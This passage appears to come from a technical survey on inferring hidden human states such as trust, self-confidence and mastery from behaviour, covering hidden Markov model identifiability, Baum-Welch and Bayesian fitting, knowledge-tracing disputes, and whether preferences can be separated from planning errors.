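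Fisher information shows how much is lost by measuring how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour changes when a hidden value changes slightly. In the invented example, if the assistant already knows the person's self-confidence, each action gives 5² × 0.82 × 0.18, or about 3.7, units of information about trust. After 100 actions, the typical error in its estimate of trust is 1/√370, or about 0.05.

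If self-confidence is unknown, some of this information is used to estimate self-confidence instead. Jiao and colleagues use a standard correction for this, which here gives 3.7 − 3.7²/3.7 = 0. The assistant learns the difference between trust and self-confidence precisely but nothing about their common level. If a questionnaire then measured self-confidence with a typical error of 0.1, the error for trust would be √(0.05² + 0.1²), or about 0.11, so better questions about self-confidence would reduce this error more than further acceptances would.

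### Evidence that separates them

The most direct remedy is to ask how sure the person is before they see the advice. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) also uses self-reports of trust to capture more than reliance. An answer is an action with its own observation model, since people may misjudge their attitudes or reply out of politeness. But even an inaccurate report helps if it depends on trust alone or self-confidence alone, rather than on the difference between them.

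How often someone checks the advice is another useful sign. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. If self-confidence affects checking less than it affects acceptance, someone who accepts 82% of the advice and rarely checks it probably has higher trust than someone who accepts just as much but checks all of it. The assistant's designers would need to test that assumption about self-confidence.

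The assistant's mistakes can also make the two people distinguishable, but only if the drop in trust depends on how much trust the person had. If a mistake reduces trust by a fifth, the first person's trust falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the second's from 0.6 to 0.48. Their self-confidence stays at 0.6 and 0.3, so their acceptance rates become 65% and 71%. If a mistake instead lowers each person's trust by 0.1, both accept 73% of the time and remain indistinguishable.

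Both rules resemble models described earlier. In the trust-POMDP of Chen and colleagues, a failure scales trust and then shifts it, whereas OPTIMo adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the current level of trust. An assistant that assumes the scaling rule will estimate trust from acceptances alone, even if the real rule is subtraction. In that case the acceptances contain no information about the level of trust, and the estimate comes from the assumption.

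People's accuracy without help is evidence of their self-confidence only if confidence is related to skill. Suppose confidence matches skill exactly, so that, working alone, the more confident person in the example gets 60% of answers right and the less confident person gets 30%. If someone gets six out of ten right, the odds that they are the more confident person rise by a factor of (0.6/0.3)⁶ × (0.4/0.7)⁴, or about 6.8. If confidence is unrelated to skill, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

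Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, explain how confidence and skill can come apart. In their model, operators hold a belief B about their own manual capability, and self-confidence gradually follows that belief. When information about their true capability C is available, the belief changes by

new B = old B + b₁ × (C − old B).

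When it is unavailable, the belief instead drifts back towards its starting value. Trust follows an equivalent belief about the automation.

Suppose a person is right 40% of the time but at first believes they are right 90% of the time, and has b₁ = 0.2 (invented values). With feedback on every task, the belief falls to 56% after five tasks and 45% after ten. Without feedback, it stays at 90%, and an observer can't infer the person's confidence from their accuracy.

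Gao and Lee also consider tasks in which operators learn about their manual capability only while working manually. Someone who hands every such task to the machine gets no feedback, so their confidence drifts back to its initial level. Accuracy is therefore likely to be the weakest guide to confidence for the people who use the assistant most. An assistant can check how closely accuracy and confidence are related by comparing people's results with their stated confidence, but it then already has a direct report of their confidence.

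### Recovering the model from behaviour

So far the assistant has known the observation model. Without that knowledge, two different models may fit all the behaviour equally well. Suppose trust is redrawn at random at every step, independently of its previous value. The table shows two invented models.

| | High trust | Acceptance if trust is high | Acceptance if trust is low | Overall acceptance | P(high trust) after an acceptance |
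|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% of steps | 0.8 | 0.3 | 55% | 73% |
| Model B | 70% of steps | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55% | 89% |

Because the steps are independent, both models give a record with k acceptances in n actions the probability 0.55ᵏ × 0.45ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so no amount of this data favours one model over the other. Within either model, the two levels of trust are easy to tell apart on average. But after seeing an acceptance, an assistant using model A would put the probability of high trust at 73%, while one using model B would put it at 89%.

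Hidden states can become distinguishable when each state depends on the one before it. In 2009, Allman, Matias and Rhodes established conditions under which hidden Markov models are identifiable for almost all parameter values. Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, build on one of their theorems to give explicit conditions. If the number of hidden states is known, the transition matrix has full rank and the observation distributions are linearly independent, then the joint distribution of three consecutive observations determines the whole model, except for the names of the states.

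The number of states has to be known because states can always be added to a model without changing its predictions. For example, high trust could be split into two states with the same behaviour and the same chances of change.

Linear independence means that no state's observation distribution is a weighted sum of the others. Two states meet this condition if their acceptance rates differ. Two possible actions allow at most two linearly independent distributions, so an assistant that records only acceptances and dismissals can meet the condition for no more than two states. The original budget table in the first section has four states and only two actions, so it does not meet the condition. Distrustful people there accept 40% of suggestions, the same rate as a mixture of 39% trusting, unsure people and 61% people who want the row left out.

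Recording more kinds of behaviour, such as requests for an explanation or edits to the cell, raises the limit. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that does not meet them may still be identifiable from longer sequences.

A transition matrix has full rank when no state's row of next-step probabilities is a weighted sum of the other rows. With two trust levels, this means the current level must affect the probabilities of the next. In models A and B it does not, so the two rows are identical and the theorem does not apply.

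Once the middle state is known, the three actions are independent of one another, so each gives separate evidence about that state. Two observations would be too few, because a model with two states and two possible actions has four unknowns: two acceptance rates and two probabilities of changing state. In a process that has settled down, pairs of actions supply only two independent facts: how often the person accepts, and how often they accept twice in a row. Triples add two more: how often they accept three times in a row, and how often they accept on the first and third occasions.

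In an invented example, model A is given some memory, so that each level of trust persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9. In model B, high trust persists with probability 0.986 and low trust with probability 0.967. High trust is still present in 50% of steps in model A and 70% in model B, overall acceptance is still 55%, and both models predict two acceptances in a row 35.25% of the time. Their predictions first differ for three acceptances in a row, which have a probability of 24.3% in model A and 23.8% in model B.

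### What relabelling leaves open

Behaviour never determines the names of the states. Swapping the labels "high trust" and "low trust" throughout a fitted model, including in the transition probabilities, leaves every prediction unchanged. Statisticians commonly remove this ambiguity by ordering the states, for instance by acceptance rate.

Ordering the states does not show what they represent. Even if three actions are enough to recover the acceptance rates of 0.8 and 0.3 exactly, the state with the higher rate could represent trust, low self-confidence or a wish to finish the task with little effort. A theorem about relabelling cannot establish which, so naming the state requires other evidence, such as questionnaires.

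The theorem also assumes that the chances of moving between states stay constant. An assistant's successes and failures change those chances, so the assistant would need to model their effects or compare stretches of behaviour that followed similar events. Researchers in education still dispute how far the parameters of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing are identifiable.

Tune, Nguyen and Roughan (2013), in *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors*, went further and claimed a necessary and sufficient condition for identifiability. Each hidden state has a list of probabilities, one for every combination of current action and next state. They claimed that the model is identifiable exactly when these lists are linearly independent.

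The memoryless model A is a counterexample, so the condition as printed is not sufficient. Its lists, (0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10) for high trust and (0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35) for low trust, are linearly independent, yet model B fits the same behaviour. The proof relies on a stricter requirement, which model A does not meet.

Different kinds of evidence are valuable, but repeated evidence of the same kind can also help if it concerns the same moment, contrary to Tune and colleagues' conclusion that extra observers help only if they have different observation models. If the assistant made two suggestions at each step, and the person judged them independently given their trust, model A predicts that both would be accepted 36.5% of the time and model B predicts 35.5%. This is consistent with the finding that repetition never separates equivalent states, because high and low trust are not equivalent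 in either model. The repeated suggestions help to recover the unknown acceptance rates.

### Types that choose differently

Economists face a similar problem when they know how a whole population chose but not what kinds of people it contains. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, ask when an analyst can work out the share of each type from these totals. A type can be a kind of person or a cognitive state that one person is in at different times, so types correspond to hidden states here. Their model also includes changing circumstances, unseen by the analyst, that affect everyone's choices.

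They prove that one circumstance in which every type chooses differently is enough to make the shares identifiable for almost all parameter values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of days are routine and everyone accepts the assistant's advice on them. On the remaining days, when money is at stake, trusting people accept and distrustful people refuse. If overall acceptance is 76%, the share of trusting people must satisfy

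share + (1 − share) × 0.60 = 0.76,

so it is 40%. If the two types also behaved alike when money was at stake, no acceptance rate could reveal their shares.

"Almost all" allows exceptions. Suppose instead that one type accepts only on routine days and the other only on days when money is at stake. If the two kinds of day are equally common, both types accept half the time, so their totals can't distinguish them. The types could be told apart if one kind of day were more common.

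Calculating the 40% share required knowing how often routine days occur. Without that frequency, the same 76% would also fit a population in which 52% of people are trusting and 50% of days are routine. So when two types of people choose differently in one circumstance, a single total is enough to work out their shares if each type's overall choice probability is known, but it is not enough to work out both the shares and those probabilities.

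For that, Kops and colleagues use repeated choices by the same people. As in the hidden Markov theorem, three occasions can be enough but two are not, and the types are again identified only up to relabelling. Here each person's type stays fixed and the data come from many people, so the method suits traits such as memory capacity. For r types, a sufficient condition is that the three occasions offer at least 2r + 2 choices in total. Three accept-or-dismiss decisions offer six, which meets the condition for two types. The four states in the budget example would need ten to meet it. The share of people of each type can never be identified from a single occasion if there are more types than choices.

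### The cost of checking a model

A computer can quickly check whether two complete models predict the same behaviour. Zubia and Jansen (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, use an older result that if two models with n and n′ states differ, they differ on some sequence of at most n + n′ − 1 observations. For two models with two states each, the limit is three actions, as in the example of models A and B with memory. For two ten-state models, the limit is 19 actions, and there are 524,288 sequences of acceptances and dismissals of that length. The algorithm avoids listing them because the quantities it compares are all combinations of at most 20 vectors.

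Finding out whether *any* other model would match is much harder. Zubia and Jansen show that a computer can always decide this with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (the class PSPACE), though it may take exponential time. They also prove that the problem is coNP-hard, so a fast method that always worked could also be used to solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. The problem remains coNP-hard if the analyst ignores relabelled copies, and even if there are only two possible observations.

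These results concern the worst case. A designer can still analyse a small model directly, or choose one that meets the easily checked conditions of Gassiat and colleagues. An efficient test seems out of reach for arbitrary large models, such as a model that combines ten human properties and allows any of its probabilities to vary. If such a model meets none of the known conditions, its designers may not be able to find out whether its parameters are identifiable.

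### How many actions it takes

Telling apart two states that are distinguishable in principle may still take more data than anyone will collect. The amount needed follows from Bayes' rule: if a person's state stays fixed, each action multiplies the odds of the first state against the second by the ratio of the action's probabilities in those states. If the acceptance rate is 0.8 in the first state and 0.3 in the second, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and a dismissal multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or 0.29.

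Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. If the person's true acceptance rate is p and the rival state's is q, the expected change in the log-odds from one action is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Starting from even odds, the assistant needs a total of ln 99, or about 4.6, to reach 99 to 1. The number of actions needed is therefore about 4.6/D. For 0.8 against 0.3,

D = 0.8 × 0.981 − 0.2 × 1.253 = 0.534,

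and 4.6/0.534 is about 9.

| True acceptance rate | Rate in the rival state | D | Actions to reach 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.534 | about 9 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.020 | about 230 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | about 920 |

When the gap between the rates is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of actions needed, so telling 0.525 and 0.50 apart would take about 3,700.

These figures describe the average log-odds, and individual records vary a good deal. With acceptance rates of 0.8 and 0.3, nine actions give odds of at least 99 to 1 only if eight or more are acceptances, because seven give 78 to 1. About 44% of people with the higher rate would accept that often, so more than half would need a longer record.

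The calculation also assumes that the assistant knows both rates. If it instead had to choose between the versions of models A and B with memory, it would need about 1,260 separate runs of three actions to reach odds of 99 to 1, because the two models make such similar predictions for three actions. A realistic assistant would have to consider many more than two models.

A person's state can also change before they have taken enough actions to identify it. If trust has a 1% chance of changing at each step, as in the first section, it has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of staying the same for 920 steps. The two people whose trust fell by a fifth after a mistake would accept 65% and 71% of the advice. Telling those rates apart takes about 460 actions, and trust would probably have recovered long before then.

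## Where do the observation model's numbers come from?

An assistant needs to observe about nine actions to distinguish an acceptance rate of 0.8 from one of 0.3, provided it has been given both rates. Designers have to estimate these rates, along with the transition model's probabilities of change. They can ask people about their state and count what they do in each state, fit the model to behaviour alone, or start with estimates from published research and correct them with new data.

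### Asking and counting

If people report their own state, calibration is mostly counting. In an invented example, people say whether their trust is high or low before each of 200 suggestions. They report high trust 120 times and accept 96 of those suggestions, and report low trust 80 times and accept 24. The estimated acceptance rates are 0.8 and 0.3, with standard errors of about 0.04 and 0.05. Successive reports can also be used to estimate the transition model, including how often low trust becomes high after correct advice.

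Mistaken reports make the two estimated rates closer together than the true rates. If trust is high half the time and one report in ten is wrong, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.35. Frequent questions also interrupt the task and may change the trust being measured.

### Fitting without labels

The Baum-Welch algorithm fits a hidden Markov model to behaviour when nobody has reported their state. It is an instance of expectation-maximisation (Helske, Helske and colleagues, 2023, *A modern approach to transition analysis and process mining with Markov models*). It uses the current model to estimate the hidden states, uses those estimates to improve the model, and repeats.

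In an invented example, the first guess at the model has acceptance rates of 0.8 under high trust and 0.3 under low trust, a 50% chance of high trust at the start, and a 90% chance that either level persists. The person accepts two suggestions and then dismisses two. One iteration has three parts.

The forward pass is the Bayes filter without the final division. It works out fₜ(z), the probability of the actions up to step t together with state z at that step:

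f₁(z) = P(z) P(a₁ | z), and fₜ₊₁(z′) = P(aₜ₊₁ | z′) × Σ P(z′ | z) fₜ(z), summed over z.

The backward pass starts at the end of the record, where g is 1, and works out gₜ(z), the probability of all the later actions if the state at step t is z:

gₜ(z) = Σ P(z′ | z) P(aₜ₊₁ | z′) gₜ₊₁(z′), summed over z′.

Multiplying the two and rescaling gives wₜ(z), the probability of state z at step t given the whole record:

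wₜ(z) = fₜ(z) gₜ(z) / Σ fₜ(y) gₜ(y), summed over every state y.

| Step | Action | P(high trust), from actions so far | P(high trust), from all four actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept | 0.73 | 0.635 |
| 2 | Accept | 0.85 | 0.555 |
| 3 | Dismiss | 0.50 | 0.281 |
| 4 | Dismiss | 0.22 | 0.225 |

After two acceptances, the filter gives an 85% probability that trust is high. The later dismissals reduce the estimate for that same moment to 56%, because trust rarely changes in this model, so it may already have been low.

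The last part treats these probabilities as fractional counts. The person spent an expected 1.696 steps in high trust, and 1.190 of them were acceptances, so the new acceptance rate is

new P(accept | z) = Σ wₜ(z) over the acceptances / Σ wₜ(z) over all steps = 1.190 / 1.696 ≈ 0.70.

For low trust, the same calculation gives 0.35. The transition model needs the probability of each pair of successive states,

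wₜ(z, z′) = fₜ(z) P(z′ | z) P(aₜ₊₁ | z′) gₜ₊₁(z′) / P(whole record),

and the new P(z′ | z) is the sum of wₜ(z, z′) divided by the sum of wₜ(z), leaving out the last step. High trust now persists with probability 0.69 and low trust with probability 0.97. The new starting probability of high trust is w₁, or 0.635. With many people, the sums run over everyone's records.

These changes raise the probability of the four actions from 0.049 to 0.084. An iteration of Baum-Welch never lowers this probability, but the method can settle on a model that is better only than similar models, so analysts usually run it from several starting points. The method can also fit chance patterns in the data. A model in which people always accept under high trust and never under low trust gives the four actions a probability of 0.25, so further iterations would probably move towards it. Four actions are far too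 few to justify rates of 1 and 0, but Baum-Welch gives no margin of error for its final values.

### Bayesian fitting, and whose data to use

Bayesian fitting treats the model's parameters as uncertain too. It starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over their values, and multiplies it by the probability of the records under each value. The result is another distribution, so the designer can see whether the data narrow the acceptance rate to about 0.8 or only to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.95.

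The designer must also decide whose records to use. A population model gives everyone the same parameters, so it can be used from a new user's first action, but it can be wrong about anyone unusual. An individual model is fitted to one person, which avoids this problem but requires enough data from that person. Xu's model of drone supervisors used five sessions from each supervisor.

A hierarchical model shares data across people while letting them differ. *StanBKT*, a software package for Bayesian fitting of knowledge tracing, uses the rule

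logit(φⱼ) = logit(φ) + δⱼ, with δⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ².

Here φ is the typical value of a parameter, φⱼ is its value for person or group j, and the logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The fit estimates σ from how much people differ.

Suppose that under high trust people typically accept 80% of suggestions and σ is 0.5, so about two-thirds of people have rates between 0.71 and 0.87 (invented numbers). A person known to have high trust accepts two suggestions out of five. The hierarchical estimate of their rate, taken at the most probable logit, is 0.73, which lies between their observed rate of 0.40 and the population's 0.80. If they go on to accept 40 out of 100, the estimate falls to 0.46.

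People may also fall into distinct groups. Helske and colleagues describe mixture hidden Markov models, in which each group has its own observation and transition models. Their example is "stayers", whose ability never changes, and "movers", whose ability does. A model that pools everyone can mistake lasting differences between people for changes in their state. If half of all users always accepted 80% of suggestions and the other half 30%, a two-state model would fit well, but the state it called "trust" would be a fixed trait, and the data would contain no information about how trust responds to a mistake.

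### Published research against a fitted model

In *Balancing the Mental Load* (2026), Van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel tested whether fitting the model's numbers improves on taking them from the literature. In their game, modelled on bomb disposal, an AI agent tells a person which wires to remember. The hidden state is how many wires the person can hold in memory, from 3 to 10, and the agent sees only whether they recall the wires correctly. Each of the 120 participants did 12 trials with one of three agents, with 40 participants per agent. Time pressure and a possible bonus made the last six trials more stressful.

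The baseline agent had no model of memory. It added a wire after each success and removed one after two failures in a row. The second agent used a POMDP based on published findings, in which capacity tends to rise with practice over the first five trials, drop when the stress begins and fall again with fatigue. It earned 100 points for matching the person's capacity, and lost 50 for exceeding it or 10 for falling short.

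The third agent used the same POMDP with parameters fitted by particle marginal Metropolis-Hastings. This method wanders through possible parameter values. At each step it proposes new ones and runs a particle filter to estimate how probable the recorded behaviour would be under them. It then moves to the new values with probability

min(1, (P(records | new) × prior(new)) / (P(records | old) × prior(old))),

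if, as in the simplest version, a proposed move and its reverse are equally likely. Values half as good as the current ones are accepted half the time, and the values it visits approximate the full distribution over parameters.

Both POMDP agents led to significantly more correct answers than the baseline, and the average number of wires did not differ significantly. The fitted agent did no better than the literature-based one. People rated 39% of trials with the literature-based agent as moderately difficult, compared with 28% for the baseline and 32% for the fitted agent. Only the literature-based agent's difficulty ratings differed significantly from the baseline's.

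The baseline was a weak comparison. Its rule settles at the number of wires where people have a 50% chance of failing twice in a row, which means they fail 71% of the time. Consistent with this, the published regression shows accuracy with the baseline falling from about 75% on the first trial to 34% on the last. With the literature-based agent, accuracy rises from 41% to 83%. Much of the POMDP agents' advantage may therefore come from their penalty for overloading people. A simple rule that aimed for 70% accuracy would have been a better test of whether inferring memory capacity helps.

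The fitted agent's parameters came from participants who had worked with the other two agents, not from the person it was assisting, so the experiment did not compare a population model with an individual one. Its prior also favoured values within about 20% of the literature-based ones, which left little room for a difference. Van Sinttruije and colleagues suggest that the original model was already broad enough, or that the fitted one was poorly fitted or overfitted. They also point out that, because the important variables are hidden, there is no straightforward way to predict whether a fitted model will work in practice.

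### What does agreement with self-reports prove?

People's ratings of their own trust can serve as a check on the model if the fitting ignores them. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, had people send a robot to deliver medicine in a simulated hospital or steer it themselves. When the robot failed, it gave a short or long explanation, apologised and promised to do better, or denied the mistake. The researchers pooled 60 trials from each of 16 participants and fitted a model with two levels of trust, using a version of Baum-Welch in which these events affect the transitions between levels.

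In the fitted model, people with high trust send the robot on 100% of simple deliveries and 91% of complex ones. For people with low trust, the figures are 51% and 46%. After a failure, people with high trust are most likely to keep it if the robot denies the mistake (88%) and least likely if it apologises (67%). A long explanation moves people from low trust to high trust 10% of the time. These comparisons rest on little data. The robot failed a quarter of the time, so there would have been about 240 failures even if people had always sent it, or 60 per message if the messages were equally common. The published estimates have no margins of error, and several are exactly 1.

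After every trial, participants also rated their trust from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the ratings and the model's probability of high trust over sets of three trials, leaving out one person who always gave the same rating. The median probability rose with the ratings, along a curve that passes through about 0.16 at a rating of 3, 0.50 at 5 and 0.82 at 7. Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that the hidden state can be interpreted as trust.

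The agreement shows that the state is related to what people call trust, and it is better evidence of this than the name the researchers chose. But the medians don't show how widely individual estimates vary. The comparison also pools people, so the same agreement could appear if people who generally give high ratings also generally send the robot, even if the model didn't track how any one person's trust changed. Failures are direct inputs to the model and probably also lower people's ratings, so the estimates and ratings could fall together even if people's choices revealed nothing about trust.

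The scoring suggests another explanation for those choices. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. With a success rate of 75%, sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average. Someone who knew the success rate would have scored more by always steering, so people who sent the robot may have overestimated its reliability or simply wanted to avoid the work.

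A stronger test would check whether the model follows changes in each person's ratings better than a running average of recent choices and failures does. Also asking about tiredness and self-confidence would show whether the hidden state matches trust more closely than it matches either of those.

### The knowledge-tracing dispute

Education researchers have argued since 2007 about whether the fitted parameters of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing measure what they are named for. *Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) gives three sets of parameters that predict the same average performance, all with a learning probability of 0.1 and a slip probability of 0.05. The last three columns of the table follow from the published parameters.

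| Parameter set | Mastered at start | Guess | Right on first try | Right on second try | Right on second try, if right on first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Knowledge" | 0.56 | 0.00 | 53% | 57% | 95% |
| "Guess" | 0.36 | 0.30 | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| "Reading Tutor" | 0.01 | 0.53 | 53% | 58% | 58% |

The choice between them affects teaching. Beck and Chang report that students need 24 practice opportunities to reach a 95% chance of mastery under the first set and 32 under the last. (The printed parameters give about 21 and 29, the same gap of eight.) Beck and Chang conclude that even large amounts of performance data cannot determine the parameters without prior beliefs about learning.

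Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, explained the pattern with one formula. Averaged over students, the chance of a right answer after j earlier opportunities is

1 − slip − A × (1 − learn)ʲ, where A = (1 − slip − guess) × (1 − mastered at start).

The guess probability and the starting mastery appear only in A, so one can rise as the other falls without changing A. All three sets have an A of about 0.42.

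The ambiguity arises when analysts fit the model to average performance, because averages discard the order of each student's answers. If nobody can guess, a student who gets the first answer right must know the skill and will probably get the next one right too. If most right answers are guesses, a right first answer predicts little about the next. The last column of the table shows how much the three sets differ when an analyst follows individual students. In the 2017 revision of his paper, van de Sande states that the full hidden Markov model has no identifiability problem as long as the data include both right and wrong answers.

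Gweon, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking student progress in a game-like learning*, still called these problems poorly understood. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, used an existing theorem about hidden Markov models (described in the previous section) to show that Bayesian knowledge tracing is identifiable under mild conditions. They argued that the real problem is *semantic model degeneracy*, in which the best-fitting parameters may contradict the ideas behind the model. They demonstrated this by fitting knowledge tracing to data from other learning processes. If skill grows in many small steps, for instance, a two-level model may classify a half-trained student as having mastered the skill and treat their errors as slips.

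Beck and Chang's experiment supports this diagnosis. It used data from 360 children who read about 1.95 million words with a reading tutor, and treated each of the 3,532 distinct words as a skill. They fitted the model by expectation-maximisation, which uses the order of each child's answers, so the ambiguity in the averages should not have arisen. Yet the fitted learning probability was 0.002 or less for 918 words. According to the fitted model, one randomly chosen word, "Rome", would have taken 5,306 encounters to master.

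Short records probably contributed. The theorem in the previous section needs three successive observations, but each child read each word only about one and a half times on average, and common words account for much of the total.

To address this, they gave each parameter a prior, which can be understood as imaginary data. The prior for starting mastery was equivalent to having already seen nine children who knew a word and six who didn't. With these priors, "Rome" took 16 encounters and no word had a learning probability as low as 0.002. How common a word is in English also explained 16% of the variation in starting mastery, up from 1%. These values are more believable, but some of their plausibility comes from the priors themselves.

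Another remedy is to set fixed limits on the guess and slip probabilities. If the two add up to more than 1, the model expects students to do worse in the "mastered" state, so a right answer lowers the estimate of mastery. *StanBKT* prevents this by capping both at 0.5. Its 2026 paper still describes identifiability as a well-known problem of the model. The cap would exclude the "Reading Tutor" set, whose guess probability is 0.53 because the speech recogniser often marked misread words as correct. A sensible limit therefore depends on how the system records answers.

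### A forgetting rate that measured difficulty

Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026), in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, found a similar problem in their own model, in which practice raises mastery continuously and forgetting lowers it, at a different rate for each topic. They proved that, with two topics and noise-free observation of mastery, the parameters are identifiable if students have rest periods and practise each topic separately at varying intensity.

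They then fitted the model to a public data set, using records from 25,000 learners on 39 topics. The fitted forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty, but this does not show that harder topics are forgotten faster. Shuffling the order of each learner's answers, which destroys any trace of forgetting, barely changed the correlation (0.83 with shuffling and 0.85 without, in the run they compared). The slip probabilities from ordinary knowledge tracing had a correlation of 0.80 with difficulty. When the researchers simulated answers on the same practice schedule with an identical forgetting rate for every topic, the fitted rates still had a correlation of 0.72.

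The model's equations explain most of this. Under steady practice, mastery settles at u / (u + forgetting rate), where u is the strength of learning. In an invented example where u is 0.3, raising the forgetting rate from 0.03 to 0.10 lowers mastery from 0.91 to 0.75. The fitted forgetting rate can therefore be high because people often get a topic wrong, even if nobody forgets anything.

People in the data did forget. Their accuracy fell from 75% after gaps of less than an hour to 59% after gaps of more than thirty days. But only 2.4% of answers came a day or more after the previous one, so long gaps had little influence on the fit. More records of the same kind would not have changed that proportion.

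### What wrong numbers cost

An assistant with the wrong observation model can be overconfident even if it applies the Bayes filter perfectly. Suppose it assumes acceptance rates of 0.8 under high trust and 0.3 under low trust, but the person's true rates are 0.6 and 0.5. Trust is fixed, and the assistant starts at 50% (all invented). Each acceptance multiplies its odds of high trust by 2.67, when the correct factor is 1.2. After five acceptances,

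assumed odds = (0.8 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 135, or 99%, and correct odds = (0.6 / 0.5)⁵ ≈ 2.5, or 71%.

If the assistant stopped showing its evidence whenever it was 95% sure that a user trusted it, then out of every 100 users who reached that threshold after accepting five suggestions in a row, about 29 who distrusted it would stop seeing the evidence.

More data would eventually correct this particular mistake. With the assumed rates, the odds of high trust tend to rise for people who accept more than 56% of suggestions and fall for everyone else. The true rates of 0.6 and 0.5 are on opposite sides of that threshold. But if the true rates were 0.75 and 0.60, both would be above it, and the assistant would end up almost certain that everyone had high trust. After about 50 actions, it would typically be 99% sure that a distrustful person had high trust.

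Assuming the wrong rationality parameter β has similar effects. In the earlier robot-arm example, the error affects only the assistant's confidence because the two goals are symmetrical. In other cases, it can distort the estimate of the hidden state. The trust model of Chen and colleagues fixes β at 1. Suppose that a person whose β is 3 thinks the robot has a 50% chance of moving the fish can safely. Success is worth 2 points and failure −4, so they let the robot try only 5% of the time. With β fixed at 1, that rate would imply that the person gives the robot only a 17% chance of success, and the model would greatly underestimate their trust.

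Such errors may affect some people more than others. Doroudi and Brunskill show in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (2019) that student models with incorrect assumptions about learning can treat groups of students inequitably. Both knowledge tracing and the simpler rule of moving students on after a set number of right answers in a row have this weakness.

### Checking a fitted model

A parameter recovery test simulates behaviour from known parameters, fits the model to it and compares the results. The worked example in *StanBKT* simulates 100 students on 30 problems, with a fifth of the answers removed. The fit gives a forgetting probability of 0.022 when the true value is 0.01, and a slip probability of 0.036 when the true value is 0.05. Both errors exceed two of the fit's own standard deviations. The printed predictions suggest that the fit ignores the gaps left by missing answers. That would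 make forgetting look about a quarter more frequent per step, which is too little to explain an estimate more than double the true value. Chance may also contribute to the errors in a single simulation, so a proper test repeats it many times. Failure is a clear warning, but even a method that passes has only been shown to work if people behave as the model assumes.

Held-out prediction tests the model on behaviour left out of the fit. Researchers can hold out whole people to test how well the model will work for new users, or hold out each person's later actions to test how well it follows someone whose earlier actions were in the fit. They often use the same ranking score as Jeevanandam and Jain's driving study, a score on which guessing gets 0.5. This score doesn't measure whether the probabilities are correct, since halving all of them would leave the ranking unchanged.

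A reliability curve tests the probabilities themselves. The designer groups predictions by their stated probability and compares that probability with how often the event happened in each group. In the trust example, after five acceptances, the assistant with the wrong rates would predict a sixth with 80% probability, but only 57% of people would accept. A few dozen cases would usually be enough to expose the error.

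All these comparisons concern actions, because nobody can observe how often trust was actually high when the assistant estimated a 99% chance that it was. A model can therefore predict actions well even if its hidden state represents something other than what it is meant to. Models A and B in the previous section would have identical reliability curves, although the same acceptance leads to different estimates of trust in each. On children held out from the fitting, Beck and Chang's models scored 0.620 with priors and 0.614 without, although their estimates of how long it takes to learn "Rome" differed by thousands of encounters. Kostanian and Beklaryan's model predicted equally well when every topic shared one forgetting rate.

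Testing whether a hidden state is what its name says requires evidence that could show it isn't. Kostanian and Beklaryan recommend at least two controls: shuffling the data so that the supposed process leaves no trace, and checking whether a much simpler model produces the same correlation. They tested the shuffling control on simulated learners with planned rest periods. When forgetting visibly affected the answers, the fitted rates correlated with the true ones (a partial correlation of 0.40, controlling for difficulty), and shuffling removed the correlation (0.03). When forgetting had almost no visible effect, the fit failed to recover this relation with or without shuffling, so the control was uninformative.

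## Can a person's aims be separated from their mistakes?

A model of goal-directed behaviour must describe what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls these the *reward* and the *planner*. The reward gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward into a *policy*, a rule for what the person does in every situation, so the planner contains all their skill, biases and errors. The noisily rational model is one possible planner. An observer can learn only the policy from the person's behaviour.

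### One behaviour, opposite aims

Suppose an assistant already knows the person's policy perfectly. In an invented version of the budget example, the person always leaves out one row. Each line of the table fits this behaviour equally well.

| Planner | What the person wants | Helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | The row left out | Leave it out |
| Picks the worst action | The row included | Put it in |
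| Leaves the row out whatever they want | Nothing in particular | None |

The first two lines are an instance of a general rule. Write p(R) for the policy that planner p produces from reward R, and define the opposite planner −p as the one that treats every reward as p would treat its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R),

so a rational person with one reward and an anti-rational person with the opposite reward act alike. They do so in every situation, so the two are observationally equivalent.

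A Bayesian assistant has the same difficulty. Suppose it considers the two aims equally likely, and gives a 95% chance that the person is noisily rational with β = 3 and a 5% chance that they are anti-rational with β = −3. Including the row and leaving it out differ in value by 1. After the person leaves the row out once, the probability that they want it out is 0.91. With further omissions it rises towards 0.95 but no higher, because a noisily rational person who wants the row out and an anti-rational person who wants it in behave the same way, so behaviour can't change the starting odds between them.

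If we assume nothing about the planner, every reward remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

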